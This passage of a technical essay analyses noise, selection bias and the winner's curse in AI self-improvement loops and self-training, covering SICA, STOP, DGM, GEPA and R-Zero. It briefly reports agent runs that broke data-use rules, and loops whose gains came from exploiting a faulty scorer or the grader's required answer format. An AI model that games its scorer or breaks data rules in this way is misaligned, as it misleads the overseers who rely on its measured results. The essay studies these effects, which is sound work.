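Suppose a parent solves 30 of 60 tasks and its child solves 24, a fall of 10 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 9.0 points, so the fall is 1.1 standard errors. The individual results might show that the child failed nine tasks the parent had solved and solved three the parent had failed. The paired standard error is then 5.6 points, and the fall is 1.8 standard errors. If the child had lost 20 tasks and gained 14, the fall would be the same but the paired standard error would be 9.6 points. Pairing reduces the standard error only if the two versions tend to succeed on the same tasks.

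### SICA's 16 versions

These formulas can settle only some questions about SICA's main run. Robeyns and colleagues tested each version of SICA on 50 fixed questions from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competition-style programming problems, and two tests of their own, one for editing files and one for finding definitions in a codebase. They published each version's accuracy, cost and time.

The last two columns of the following table are estimates. They come from applying SICA's utility formula, which combines accuracy with cost and speed, to the published averages. The estimates weight the four benchmarks equally and leave out the penalty for timeouts. The likely parent is the earlier version with the highest estimated utility.

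| Version | SWE-bench | Mean of four benchmarks | Cost per problem | Time per problem | Estimated utility | Likely parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 49.8% | $1.91 | 130 s | 0.593 | – |
| 1 | 14% | 48.8% | $1.71 | 124 s | 0.598 | 0 |
| 2 | 17% | 49.5% | $2.45 | 151 s | 0.560 | 1 |
| 3 | 22% | 50.3% | $1.84 | 127 s | 0.600 | 1 |
| 4 | 38% | 52.8% | $2.70 | 148 s | 0.573 | 3 |
| 5 | 30% | 52.3% | $2.17 | 135 s | 0.595 | 3 |
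| 6 | 37% | 57.0% | $2.21 | 134 s | 0.618 | 3 |
| 7 | 33% | 54.5% | $2.15 | 135 s | 0.606 | 6 |
| 8 | 27% | 54.3% | $2.03 | 129 s | 0.613 | 6 |
| 9 | 47% | 59.0% | $2.03 | 126 s | 0.639 | 6 |
| 10 | 46% | 60.0% | $1.77 | 107 s | 0.667 | 9 |
| 11 | 44% | 61.5% | $2.25 | 130 s | 0.643 | 10 |
| 12 | 44% | 59.3% | $1.58 | 104 s | 0.670 | 10 |
| 13 | 27% | 53.5% | $1.66 | 113 s | 0.632 | 12 |
| 14 | 53% | 62.0% | $2.20 | 117 s | 0.657 | 12 |
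| 15 | 51% | 63.3% | $1.70 | 115 s | 0.678 | 12 |

The largest fall on SWE-bench among the 15 changes from one version to the next is from 44% to 27%, at version 13. With 50 questions, the binomial standard errors of the two scores are 7.0 and 6.3 points, so the standard error of the difference is 9.4 points and the fall is about 1.8 standard errors. If the versions were all equally good, the largest fall in 15 comparisons would average about 1.7 standard errors, so version 13 might be no worse than version 12.

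The calculation probably overstates the noise, though, because every version answered the same 50 questions. If the run-to-run error was 70% of the binomial error, as in the median setup of Bjarnason and colleagues, the fall is 2.6 standard errors, and the chance of at least one fall that large occurring by luck in 15 comparisons is only about 7%. So version 13 was probably worse on these questions, though this is far from certain. The published table gives only totals, and a paired comparison would need the results for each question.

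A score of 27% on 50 questions would require 13.5 correct answers, so the figures can't be simple counts of passes on all 50. SICA may have given partial credit, or some results may be missing. Missing results would increase the noise, while partial credit would reduce it, since p(1 − p) is the largest variance that a score between 0 and 1 can have when its average is p.

A slow server could also explain version 13's score, because SICA has a time limit. The average time rose only from 104 to 113 seconds, which doesn't suggest a general slowdown, but that average could still include a few extra timeouts on SWE-bench.

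By these estimates, only seven of the 15 versions after the first were written by the version in the row above, so consecutive rows often don't compare a parent with its child. Version 14 has the highest SWE-bench score, but it cost more and ran slower than version 12, so version 12 probably wrote version 15 as well. Versions 14 and 15, which scored 53% and 51%, would then have the same parent, and version 15 would be seven points better than that parent. However, version 12 leads version 10 by only 0.004, so version 10 may have written the last three versions instead. In that case, the fall to version 13's score would have been from 46% rather than 44%.

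A version can also have a higher utility despite a lower SWE-bench score. Version 10 scored one point lower than version 9 on SWE-bench, but it was faster, cheaper and better on average over the four benchmarks.

The overall rise is much harder to explain by chance. The increase from 17% to 51% is 3.8 standard errors, even using the larger binomial error. The rise also appears in averages over several versions. The first four versions averaged 17.5% and none scored above 22%, while the last seven averaged 44.6% and only version 13 scored below 44%.

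### When identical starts diverge

In STOP, the language model's randomness affects both the code of each new improver and the score that improver gets when it works on the tasks. More tests would make the measured score more accurate, but they wouldn't change the real differences in quality that come from randomness in writing the code. The same parent could produce a child with a true score of 50% or one with 40%, and the next round would start from whichever one the loop kept.

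The experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka separates the two effects unusually well. In each run, an agent received the same program for predicting flight delays and tried to improve the program's training code. The researchers paired three agents with two models and ran each pairing 52 times. They scored the results on a million flights that no agent had access to. The score is the chance that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, and the starting program scored 0.7148.

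With so many flights, the scoring error was only about 0.0005, and retraining a finished program changed its score by about 0.0002. Excluding ten runs that broke the rules on using data, the typical standard deviation between runs of the same agent and model pairing was 0.0107, about 20 times as large as both errors combined. Nearly all of the spread therefore came from real differences between the programs. It was also larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages, so luck in a single run mattered more than the choice of agent and model.

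SICA's siblings suggest something similar. Versions 13, 14 and 15 probably share a parent but scored 27%, 53% and 51% on SWE-bench. Across all five groups of likely siblings in the table, scores within a group have a standard deviation of 9.2 points. Binomial error alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.6 points, or about 4.6 if the binomial formula overstates the noise by the usual amount. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of roughly 6 to 8 points for real differences between siblings. The estimate is rough because the groups are small, the parents are uncertain, and later siblings could read a longer record of past attempts.

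Random changes to a system's true score add up over many rounds, but measurement error doesn't grow if the tests stay the same. Suppose several runs start from the same seed, always build on the latest version, and gain or lose a random amount each round with a standard deviation of 3 points. Their true scores would have a standard deviation of 6 points after four rounds and 12 after sixteen, because the spread grows with the square root of the number of rounds. It would grow faster if an early edit also made a version better or worse at rewriting itself. Robeyns and colleagues similarly suspected that the influence of early ideas on later ones might make SICA's runs differ more.

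*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) examined whether early bad luck compounds in agents that browse the web and save notes for later tasks. An unlucky start can leave an agent with poor notes, which then affect everything it does afterwards. Measures of variation between runs were higher than for the same agent without notes in 17 of 24 cases, and more than 50% higher in 11 of them. These increases fit the explanation, but each measure comes from only three runs. If the notes made no difference and the measures were standard deviations, chance alone would produce increases of more than 50% in about seven of the 24 cases.

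## What happens when versions are selected on noisy scores

A measured score is about as likely to be too high as too low. But a version is more likely to come first when luck has raised its score, so when a loop picks the version with the highest score, that score tends to be higher than the version's true score. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

### The best of 20 equal versions

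Take the 60 fixed tasks from the earlier example, with a true score of 40% and a run-to-run error of 3.5 points (3.54 before rounding). Suppose a loop makes 20 versions and none of the edits has any effect, so every version has a true score of 40%. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest measured score will on average be

40 + κ × 3.54

where κ depends only on the number of versions. For 20 versions it is 1.87, so the winner scores about 46.6%. The whole gain is noise.

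| Versions tested | κ | Average best score, error of 3.5 points | Average best score, error of 6.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 42.0% | 43.6% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 44.1% | 47.4% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 46.6% | 51.8% |
| 80 | 2.43 | 48.6% | 55.3% |

The last column uses the binomial error, for the case where each version gets its own random draw of tasks.

A plot of the best score so far in this loop would rise quickly and then flatten, much as it would for a system that really improves and then approaches its limit.

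If someone tests the winner again, its new score averages 40% and is below 46.6% about 97% of the time. The log would then show a fall of six or seven points, and a reader might blame the latest edit, even though all the versions were equally good.

Usually some versions really are better. Let s be the standard deviation of their true scores and e the measurement error. The winner's average true advantage over the other versions is then

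true advantage = s²/(s² + e²) × measured advantage

With s = 3 and e = 3.54, the top scorer among 20 versions has an average measured score of 48.7% and an average true score of 43.6%. Picking it gives a real gain of 3.6 points over an average version, but the measured gain is 8.7 points, more than twice as large.

This formula is the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. In decision analysis, Smith and Winkler (2006) called the same effect the optimizer's curse. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect its true value to be lower than the estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, adapt these results to loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. They scored every candidate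 on both the loop's own test and 600 held-out items. With tests of 16 items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured advantage over its generation remained on the held-out items. The formula predicted that share with an average error of 0.06, which fell to 0.03 when they replaced the normal distribution with the observed one.

### Accepting a worse child

Now consider a loop that compares one child with its parent and keeps the child if it scores higher. If the loop tests both, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 5.0 points. A child that is truly 3 points worse then beats its parent about 27% of the time, and one that is truly 3 points better loses just as often. (This ignores ties.)

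A child that is actually 3 points worse than its parent outscores it only when noise shifts the difference by more than 3 points in the child's favor. When that happens, the average shift is about 6 points, so the log typically shows a gain of about 3 points and the child doesn't look like a borderline case. Testing more children per round makes such an error more likely. If a parent has five children that are all 3 points worse, at least one outscores it about 60% of the time.

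The damage from this depends on how often good edits are proposed. Suppose one proposed edit in five adds 3 points and the other four each subtract 3. Then 60% of the accepted edits are harmful, and the true score falls by about 4.5 points on average over 20 proposals. Every accepted edit would still appear in the log as an improvement.

The rate of one good edit in five may be roughly right for prompts. In Hu and Tang's runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version.

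In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) counted how often a self-improvement loop accepted changes that didn't help. Small Qwen models (open models from Alibaba) solved school mathematics problems while another model proposed changes to their prompt. The loop kept any change that raised the score on the same 40 problems, and ZayxShawn tested each accepted change on 120 others. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. The loop accepted about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them brought no gain on the other problems. In a second experiment, where no large improvement was available and the models answered with more randomness, the loop accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain.

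The smallest model lost 4.9 points in the second experiment, while the largest lost nothing. Many of the accepted changes were probably harmless, since "no gain" includes changes with no effect, and a check on 120 problems has a sizeable error. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in their exploratory runs but couldn't reproduce it in a study with a plan fixed in advance. The loops in that study ended 0.6 points below their start, with a standard error of 0.7. It is therefore well established that loops accept changes they shouldn't, but less well established that performance falls overall.

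Checking each edit more carefully still lets small losses through. *DarwinX* (2026) describes HarnessX, a system that tests every edit before accepting it but accumulates regressions too small for the test to detect.

### The lucky parent

The calculation changes if the loop doesn't retest the parent. Many loops save money by comparing each child with the parent's recorded score. SICA, for example, builds on the version with the highest recorded utility.

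Suppose the winner of the 20 equal versions becomes the parent, with a recorded score of 46.6% and a true score of 40%. A child with a true score of 43% is a real improvement, but it scores below 46.6% about 85% of the time. On average, the loop would need to produce six or seven children this good to accept one. The accepted child would also have been lucky, with a recorded score averaging 48.4%, so the next improvement would be even harder to accept. A plot of the recorded scores would make it look as if the system had reached its limit.

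The inflated record also keeps bad children out. A child with a true score of 37% beats a recorded 46.6% only about once in 300 tries, but it beats a retested parent 27% of the time. Even when no edit has any effect, a loop that retests its parent accepts about ten of 20 children in a row, while a loop that relies on records accepts between two and three. Retesting therefore makes a loop less likely to stall but more likely to drift.

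Hu and Tang call the stall "lock-in" and found indirect signs of it. In a loop with 16 test items, edits accepted after the first overstated their gain by 5.2 points, compared with the 9.7 their model predicts for a fresh test. An inflated record would have this effect, because the parent's luck is subtracted from the child's when the gain is measured. But they didn't isolate the cause. They also tried drawing new test items in every round, which should prevent lock-in, and the final gain did not rise. They tried this in only one setting with three runs, so it's weak evidence either way.

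In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a version whose score is too high by chance can't keep other versions out of the archive, because the archive admits any child that still works. But that version is chosen as a parent more often than its true performance warrants, which wastes some rounds. Under the DGM's formula, a version recorded at 46.6% is about 1.5 times as likely to become a parent as an equally good version recorded at 40%, if both have the same number of children so far.

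All of this applies beyond language models. Evolution strategies are search methods that mutate candidates and keep the best scorers. By the 1990s, researchers were studying how to make them converge when scores are noisy, for instance in a 1994 paper by Hammel and Bäck.

### Reusing one benchmark for many rounds

The false gains described so far come from lucky runs, which a second run on the same tasks would expose. A loop that uses the same 60 tasks in every round can also adapt to the tasks themselves. For example, an edit might add a rule about an unusual date format that three of the 60 tasks happen to need. The score rises by five points and stays there however often the loop repeats the test. But the agent has hardly improved if only one task in a thousand needs the rule elsewhere.

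This can happen even if the language model never sees the tasks. STOP hides the parity puzzle from the model that rewrites the improver, but it still uses scores to choose which candidate to keep, and the next round starts from that candidate. Information about the tasks enters the code through these choices.

Statisticians study this problem under the name adaptive data analysis. The usual error estimates for a test set assume that nobody chose the system being tested by looking at earlier results from the same set. Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" in 2015 for cases where researchers have to make choices that way. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to prompt search. It distinguishes which candidate looked best on the tasks used in the search from how well the whole procedure would do on new tasks if someone ran it again and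 deployed whatever it returned. People who want to use the system need to know the second.

The gap is much smaller when there are more test items. In the main study by Hu and Tang, loops reused one set of test items for the whole run. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points with 16 test items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Most of the excess built up in the early generations, which makes sense if an inflated best score then blocks further changes.

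A loop can overstate a score without making a poor choice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, testing prompts on 256 items instead of 16 removed most of the overstatement but made no clear difference to the real result, because the prompts had little room to improve. The larger test did help on TREC, a set of questions to sort into 50 types, where loops using 256 items ended 6 to 11 points higher on held-out questions than loops using 16.

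### What STOP's guarantee covers

Zelikman and colleagues address overfitting with the guarantee described earlier, which is Lemma 1 in their paper. It limits the gap ε between a program's measured meta-utility on n independent tasks and its average over all possible tasks. For programs of up to 1,000 characters over a 128-character alphabet, keeping that gap below 0.1 with 95% confidence takes

(1,000 × ln 128 + ln 20)/0.1² ≈ 485,000 tasks

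Nearly all of that comes from the length of the programs. The proof has two steps, and the first is cheap. For one program fixed in advance, the Chernoff bound puts the chance of an error of ε or more at no more than 2 exp(−2nε²), so 185 tasks are enough. The second step, the union bound, adds up the failure chances of all the programs the loop might choose. There are about 10²¹⁰⁷ strings of up to 1,000 characters, nearly all of them gibberish, and the lemma covers every one. (A tighter version of the same proof halves the number of tasks, which would still leave about 243,000.)

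Scores run from 0 to 1, but with five tasks the lemma guarantees only that the error is below 31. With fewer than about 4,900 tasks, it guarantees nothing useful. STOP's five tasks were also copies of a single task, not independent draws, so the lemma doesn't cover that experiment's performance on other kinds of task.

If measured scores can be off by up to ε, the program with the highest measured score can be up to 2ε worse than the best program, because the first may be overrated by ε and the second underrated by ε. Even with 485,000 tasks, the guarantee would allow a loss of 20 percentage points.

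These figures reflect how little the lemma assumes about the search, and don't mean that STOP overfitted. A real loop can reach far fewer programs than there are strings. Suppose it tests five candidates in each of ten rounds, and the only information that passes from the tasks to later candidates is which candidate won each round. If we fix the language model's random choices in advance, there are at most 5 + 25 + … + 5¹⁰, or about 12 million, programs the loop could produce. The same two proof steps then require only about 1,000 tasks. An improver that uses the scores themselves to guide its search could reach more programs, so this count wouldn't cover all the improvers GPT-4 wrote.

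Testing is an easier way than proof to find out whether a particular loop overfitted. The GPT-4 runs of STOP improved on parity instances they hadn't used during the search, and the improver from the transfer test beat the seed on five other tasks. Those results are much stronger evidence for the gains than Lemma 1 is.

### When the score itself is wrong

Lemma 1 is about how close a measured average is to the true average of the utility, but the utility itself may measure the wrong thing. For example, an array-shape error once made the parity scorer report an accuracy of more than 1,000%. The error would have recurred in every repeat and on every new instance. It was easy to notice because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but a fault that raised a score from 60% to 75% would look like a real improvement.

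The three kinds of false gain behave differently in a retest:

| Cause of the gain | New runs on the same tasks | New tasks, same scorer | Corrected scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky runs | Disappears | Disappears | Needs new runs |
| Adaptation to the tasks | Remains | Disappears | Needs new tasks |
| Faulty scorer | Remains | Usually remains | Disappears |

Noise makes a loop more likely to build on a fault. An edit that really adds one or two points is hard to tell from luck, while an edit that exploits the scorer may add 20 points and win every comparison. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in the largest reported gains from methods that evolve an agent's prompts and other instructions. Many of the gains came from a one-sentence rule, such as giving the answer in the one format that the grader accepted. Adding only that rule to the original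 agent reproduced a median of 90% of the gain. When the researchers corrected the scoring and graded the same evolved agents again, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

Some of these gains are real in a narrow sense, because an agent that uses the required format is more useful to people who need it. But they are weak evidence of whether a loop can keep finding improvements after the first easy one.

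### Scoring the winners again

Zeng and colleagues also ran the most direct test of selection on lucky runs. They took 16 finished Terminal-Bench runs of SkillOpt-Lite, which writes instructions called skills, and GEPA, which rewrites prompts after reflecting on failures. The loops had tried each task once per version. The researchers ran every version eight more times on each of the same tasks. The loops' own scores had shown gains reaching 6.9 to 9.0 points, but in the reruns the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Since the tasks were the same, adaptation to them can't explain the difference.

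The versions did change, though. All runs of a method started from the same point, and by the last round their true scores had a standard deviation of about 2 to 5 points, depending on the method and model. A random walk would produce this kind of spread, with some runs drifting up and others down.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that loops stall because they can't identify good proposals, even when some are available. They generated 100 skills and found one that scored 8.3 points above the group's average. That gap is itself subject to the winner's curse. Each skill's score came from 160 attempts, which gives a binomial error of about 4 points, and with that much error the best of 100 equally good skills would score about 10 points above average by chance. The real run-to-run error is smaller because the tasks were fixed, but luck could still account for much of the 8.3 points. A second comparison,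 in which the researchers picked the best skill for each task separately, is more convincing because the result was more than 3 points higher than in a simulation of 100 equally good skills.

In a separate test, the usual way of choosing between two skills, using only one attempt per skill on each task, picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. But with the 60-task test used above, a loop would pick the better of two versions about 73% of the time if they differed by 3 points. The chance-level result therefore applies to very small tests and small differences, not to every loop.

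Hu and Tang retested GEPA on new items instead of repeating the old ones. The first column of results below shows the gain on the scores GEPA used to choose its final prompt, and the second shows the gain on 600 held-out items. The task in Banking77 is to sort bank customers' requests by type.

| Starting point and task | Validation items | Gain by GEPA's own scores | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
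| Simple prompt, TREC | 16 | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Simple prompt, Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GEPA's own best prompt, TREC | 16 | 25.0 points | 1.6 points |
| GEPA's own best prompt, Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 points | 4.1 points |
| GEPA's own best prompt, TREC | 256 | 3.0 points | 0.8 points |
| GEPA's own best prompt, Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 points | 1.9 points |

The first row shows that an overstated gain can still be large and real. The rows that start from GEPA's own best prompt are closer to the later rounds of a self-improvement loop, where the easy gains have already been made and most of the remaining measured gain is selection bias. The GEPA paper reports accuracy on separate test sets, so these figures don't count against its published results.

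A retest can also mislead if its conditions differ from those of the search. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares an evolutionary search for reward functions with a random search. The researchers retested three finalists from each, using ten new random seeds per task instead of three. The winner's curse predicts that finalists' scores will fall on a retest. The scores of all three evolutionary finalists did fall, but those of all three random-search finalists rose, one of them from 0.510 to 0.619. The new seeds may have been easier, in which case the evolutionary finalists were even more overrated than their fall suggests. Retesting the starting version along with the winners would help to separate the effect of easier seeds from the winner's curse.

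Searches that rewrite an agent's code have fared better in retests. Wang and colleagues compared three methods that started from the same agent, which scored 40% on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The final agents scored 50.0% with SICA, 53.3% with the DGM and 56.7% with HGM. All three gains are larger than the 6.6 points that noise alone would give the best of 20 equal versions. But HGM's agent solved only two more tasks than the DGM's, which solved only two more than SICA's, so the ranking could easily be luck.

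A larger HGM run used all 500 tasks and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the first and last agents on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had not used. The last agent solved 11 more of these tasks than the first, raising the score from 34.8% to 40.1%. That gain is only 1.1 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent, though a paired comparison would probably be more precise. The smaller gain on new tasks is consistent with selection bias, but these tasks were also harder for both agents.

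Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, provide firmer evidence because they repeated every search twelve times. Their version of HGM tested 144 or 176 children per run on 64 or 48 programming tasks and returned the one with the highest score. By the reasoning above, those winning scores should be badly inflated. But on separate tasks, the returned agents still beat the starting scaffold by an average of 3.7 to 6.6 points across two models and two benchmarks, with standard errors of 1.0 to 1.5 points. Selecting on a small test can therefore still produce real improvement, even though the winning score exaggerates it.

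The results vary more between methods in *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports eight new runs for each of 16 evolved agents and their starting versions. Eleven of the 16 improved, and the changes ranged from −2.2 to +6.6 points, with a mean of +2.0. All eight agents from the two methods that focus on engineering the agent's implementation improved. The eight agents from the two methods that turn feedback into reusable lessons lost 0.3 points on average.

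Each of the 16 agents also solved some tasks that its starting version had failed in all eight runs, and failed some that its starting version had solved at least once. Much of this could be chance rather than skills gained and lost. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task will solve it at least once in eight runs 57% of the time, so two identical agents would differ in this way on such a task about half the time. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a model that was evaluated twice on the same 200 mathematics problems with no further training. The model appeared to have learned six of the problems and forgotten nine.

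## Loops in which a model trains on its own output

Most of the loops described so far rewrite the scaffold, but a loop can also retrain the language model. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold changes as faster and easier to undo, and retraining as a slower way to make gains last across many kinds of task.

A round of retraining usually goes like this:

1. The current model writes several answers to each question in a set. In some systems it also writes the questions.
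2. A filter or grader decides which answers to keep.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives answers like these more often.
4. The retrained model starts the next round.

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) described an early loop of this kind, a year before STOP. A model wrote out its reasoning for questions with known answers. When it got one wrong, it tried again after being shown the correct answer. The researchers then trained it on all the reasoning that ended in a correct answer. Later that year, *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* removed the need for known answers by having the model answer each question several times and using its most common answer as the label.

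A model that trains on its own output can also get better at tasks without getting better at self-improvement. Training rewards good answers, but the next round may also depend on how well the model grades answers, how useful the problems it writes are, and how much its answers vary. Variety matters because a filter can only select from the answers the model produces.

### Better answers with less variety

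In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) ran five rounds of training with LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. The tasks were common-sense questions, school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and short programs (MBPP). In the first round, the models trained on the answers supplied with each dataset. After that, each model wrote 50 answers per training question, and the researchers sorted these into right and wrong by comparing them with the known answer.

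The study compared three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce correct answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and makes the right one more likely and the wrong one less likely. The third method alternates between the two.

Accuracy on a single attempt rose after the first round in all 36 combinations of model, task and method, by 0.4 to 12.3 points. Selection bias inflates these gains because they are measured at each run's best round on the test set. On MBPP, a gain of 0.4 points is only two problems, but the larger gains are clearly real. Accuracy tended to level off or fall slightly after four or five rounds.

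Wu and colleagues then examined Mistral-7B and found what they call self-improvement reversal, where accuracy rises while other abilities decline. They gave the first-round version up to 64 attempts at each problem it had failed but a later version had solved. It solved nearly all of them, so they concluded that the later rounds had mostly taught the model to pick correct answers it could already produce.

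This test is weaker than it looks, because random guessing on a question with five options will almost certainly be right at least once in 64 tries, and a model with a 5% chance per try of solving an open-ended problem will solve it at least once 96% of the time. It is also very useful to a user when a model can reliably solve a problem it used to solve 5% of the time, even if it has gained no new ability.

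The loss of variety matters more for later rounds. The model's answers became less varied in wording, meaning and equations, whether they were correct or incorrect. If the chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt falls from 5% to 1% because the model has settled on one wrong approach, the chance of getting at least one correct answer in 50 attempts falls from 92% to 39%. All three methods leave a problem out of the training data when no attempt produces a correct answer.

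Harder problems suffered too. After training on GSM8K, the models took a test of MATH algebra problems with five levels of difficulty. Supervised fine-tuning and the alternating method lowered overall accuracy. DPO raised it, but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels, which Wu and colleagues measure as

(accuracy on level 1 − accuracy on level 5)/accuracy on level 1

They interpret the wider gap as a gain on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, but the gap can also widen when both scores rise. If accuracy goes from 60% to 70% on level 1 and from 15% to 16% on level 5, the gap grows from 0.75 to 0.77.

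Since the grader in these experiments used known answers, bad grading is an unlikely cause of the losses.

### When the model's own agreement is the grade

Without known answers, many loops reward a model for agreeing with itself. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the majority answer to a question never changes and every update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1. In the ideal case, each update multiplies the odds against that answer by e^(−1/β), where β sets how strongly training resists change.

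Suppose a model answers "12" in 40% of attempts and the correct "15" in 35%, and is rewarded for giving its majority answer. If each update doubles the odds of that answer, then after five updates the model will say "12" about 96% of the time and "15" less than 3% of the time. Its average reward will have more than doubled, while its accuracy on this question will have fallen sharply. If "15" had been slightly more common than "12" at the start, the same process would have made the model almost always right.

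On its own, the theorem predicts a plateau. The model would end up giving every question the answer that was most common at the start of training, and majority answers tend to be right more often than single ones. But in experiments by He et al., accuracy rose and then fell. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on the true answers. Then the model's answers to each question kept agreeing more, while accuracy on three competition tests declined. They tuned the settings for five rewards of this type, and nearly all the runs eventually got worse. The most stable one lasted about 1,000 training steps.

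The collapse probably involves interactions between problems, which the theorem leaves out. Training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse, but training on 512 or more did. The results for 32 and 512 held across all three training seeds (a seed fixes the random choices made during training). Wrong labels sometimes do little harm in a small training set, since the model improved on two competition tests after training on 32 problems chosen so that nearly all of its majority answers were wrong.

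Self-grading works better when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. In the number game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution takes a search, while checking one takes a single calculation. In a study by He and colleagues, models that graded their own Countdown solutions ended up more accurate than models rewarded for confidence. The grades became less accurate around step 200 of training, when the model was finding wrong answers that its own check accepted, but they later recovered.

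Even here, grading was a separate skill. The 1.7B base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions learned with both.

Grading rules can also be wrong in some rounds and right in others. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a loop that uses fixed rules to label one of two answers as better. One rule labels an answer built up from subtasks as the better one. In the first round, an independent evaluator preferred that answer only 21.1% of the time, and the rate stayed below 50% for three rounds. The rule became reliable only once the model could solve the subtasks.

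### Self-play scores by round

In self-play, the model also writes its own problems. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward, before a penalty for repetitive questions, is

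1 − 2|p − 1/2|

A question with 50% agreement scores 1, and one with 90% agreement scores 0.2. The Solver then trains on questions where three to seven of the ten answers agreed.

| Average mathematics score | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B model | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B model | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

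All three models gained most in the first round and ended below their peak, though well above their starting score. Huang and colleagues say that larger models go longer before their performance declines. The order in which the models peaked fits this claim, but the 1.7B model's round 2 peak is only 0.01 points above its round 1 score.

Over the first three rounds, the accuracy of the labels, judged against answers from GPT-4o, fell from 79% to 69% to 63%. The questions were getting harder. The Solver from round 1 scored 59% on the first set and 47% on the third. So the labels can deteriorate even if the Solver doesn't. The reward contributes to this because it favours questions on which the Solver's answers are split, and a vote is least reliable on those questions.

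Performance can keep rising for a while as the labels a model trains on get worse. In *VisPlay* (2025), which applies self-play to questions about images, label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% while the model's accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 44% to 49%. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) attributes a decline after round 5 or 6 to decaying training data, but some of the drops are small, such as from 21.7 to 21.0 on one benchmark.

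Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, designed a system called DiagEvo to delay the decline. A separate model compares the Solver's failed attempts with attempts that match the label and records the causes of error. The Challenger then writes new questions about those causes. A filter removes questions where the leading answer has less than 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up.

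With an 8B model, DiagEvo's average mathematics score peaked at 72.3% in round 5 and fell to 71.4% by round 7. A version with the same filter but no record of errors peaked at 69.5% in round 3 and fell to 68.0%. All three DiagEvo runs did best in round 5 on a separate validation set. If every round were equally likely to be the best, three runs would have the same best round only about 2% of the time, so the peak is probably not luck. On round 5 questions, the record and the filter together raised label accuracy from 65% to 75%. Better labels may have helped, but the record also changed which questions the Solver practised on.

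Some systems didn't decline in the rounds tested. *Tool-R0* (2026) reports steady gains over five rounds of self-play for its larger model, with no sign of levelling off.

A more capable Challenger can also earn a high reward with problems that teach the Solver nothing. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) considers a Challenger whose reward depends on the Solver's success rate s, as in s^a(1 − s)^b. The reward is highest near s = a/(a + b). If a and b are equal, this is 50%, which the Challenger could reach by having the Solver guess coin flips.

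In self-play, a model's reward can fall without any loss of skill because the questions have changed. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the Solver gets new questions every ten training steps, and its reward drops sharply each time because the new questions are harder.

### Training on raw generated text

Some researchers have tested a simpler loop, in which a model writes ordinary text and then continues its pre-training on that text. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of this loop with the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo-2, an open model whose training text is public.

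In each round, the model wrote a billion tokens and then trained on them. It started each text from nothing, or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document. The researchers measured its average score on six benchmarks and its perplexity on the original training text. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better.

| Average benchmark score | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
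| 7B, no opening tokens | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B, no opening tokens | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

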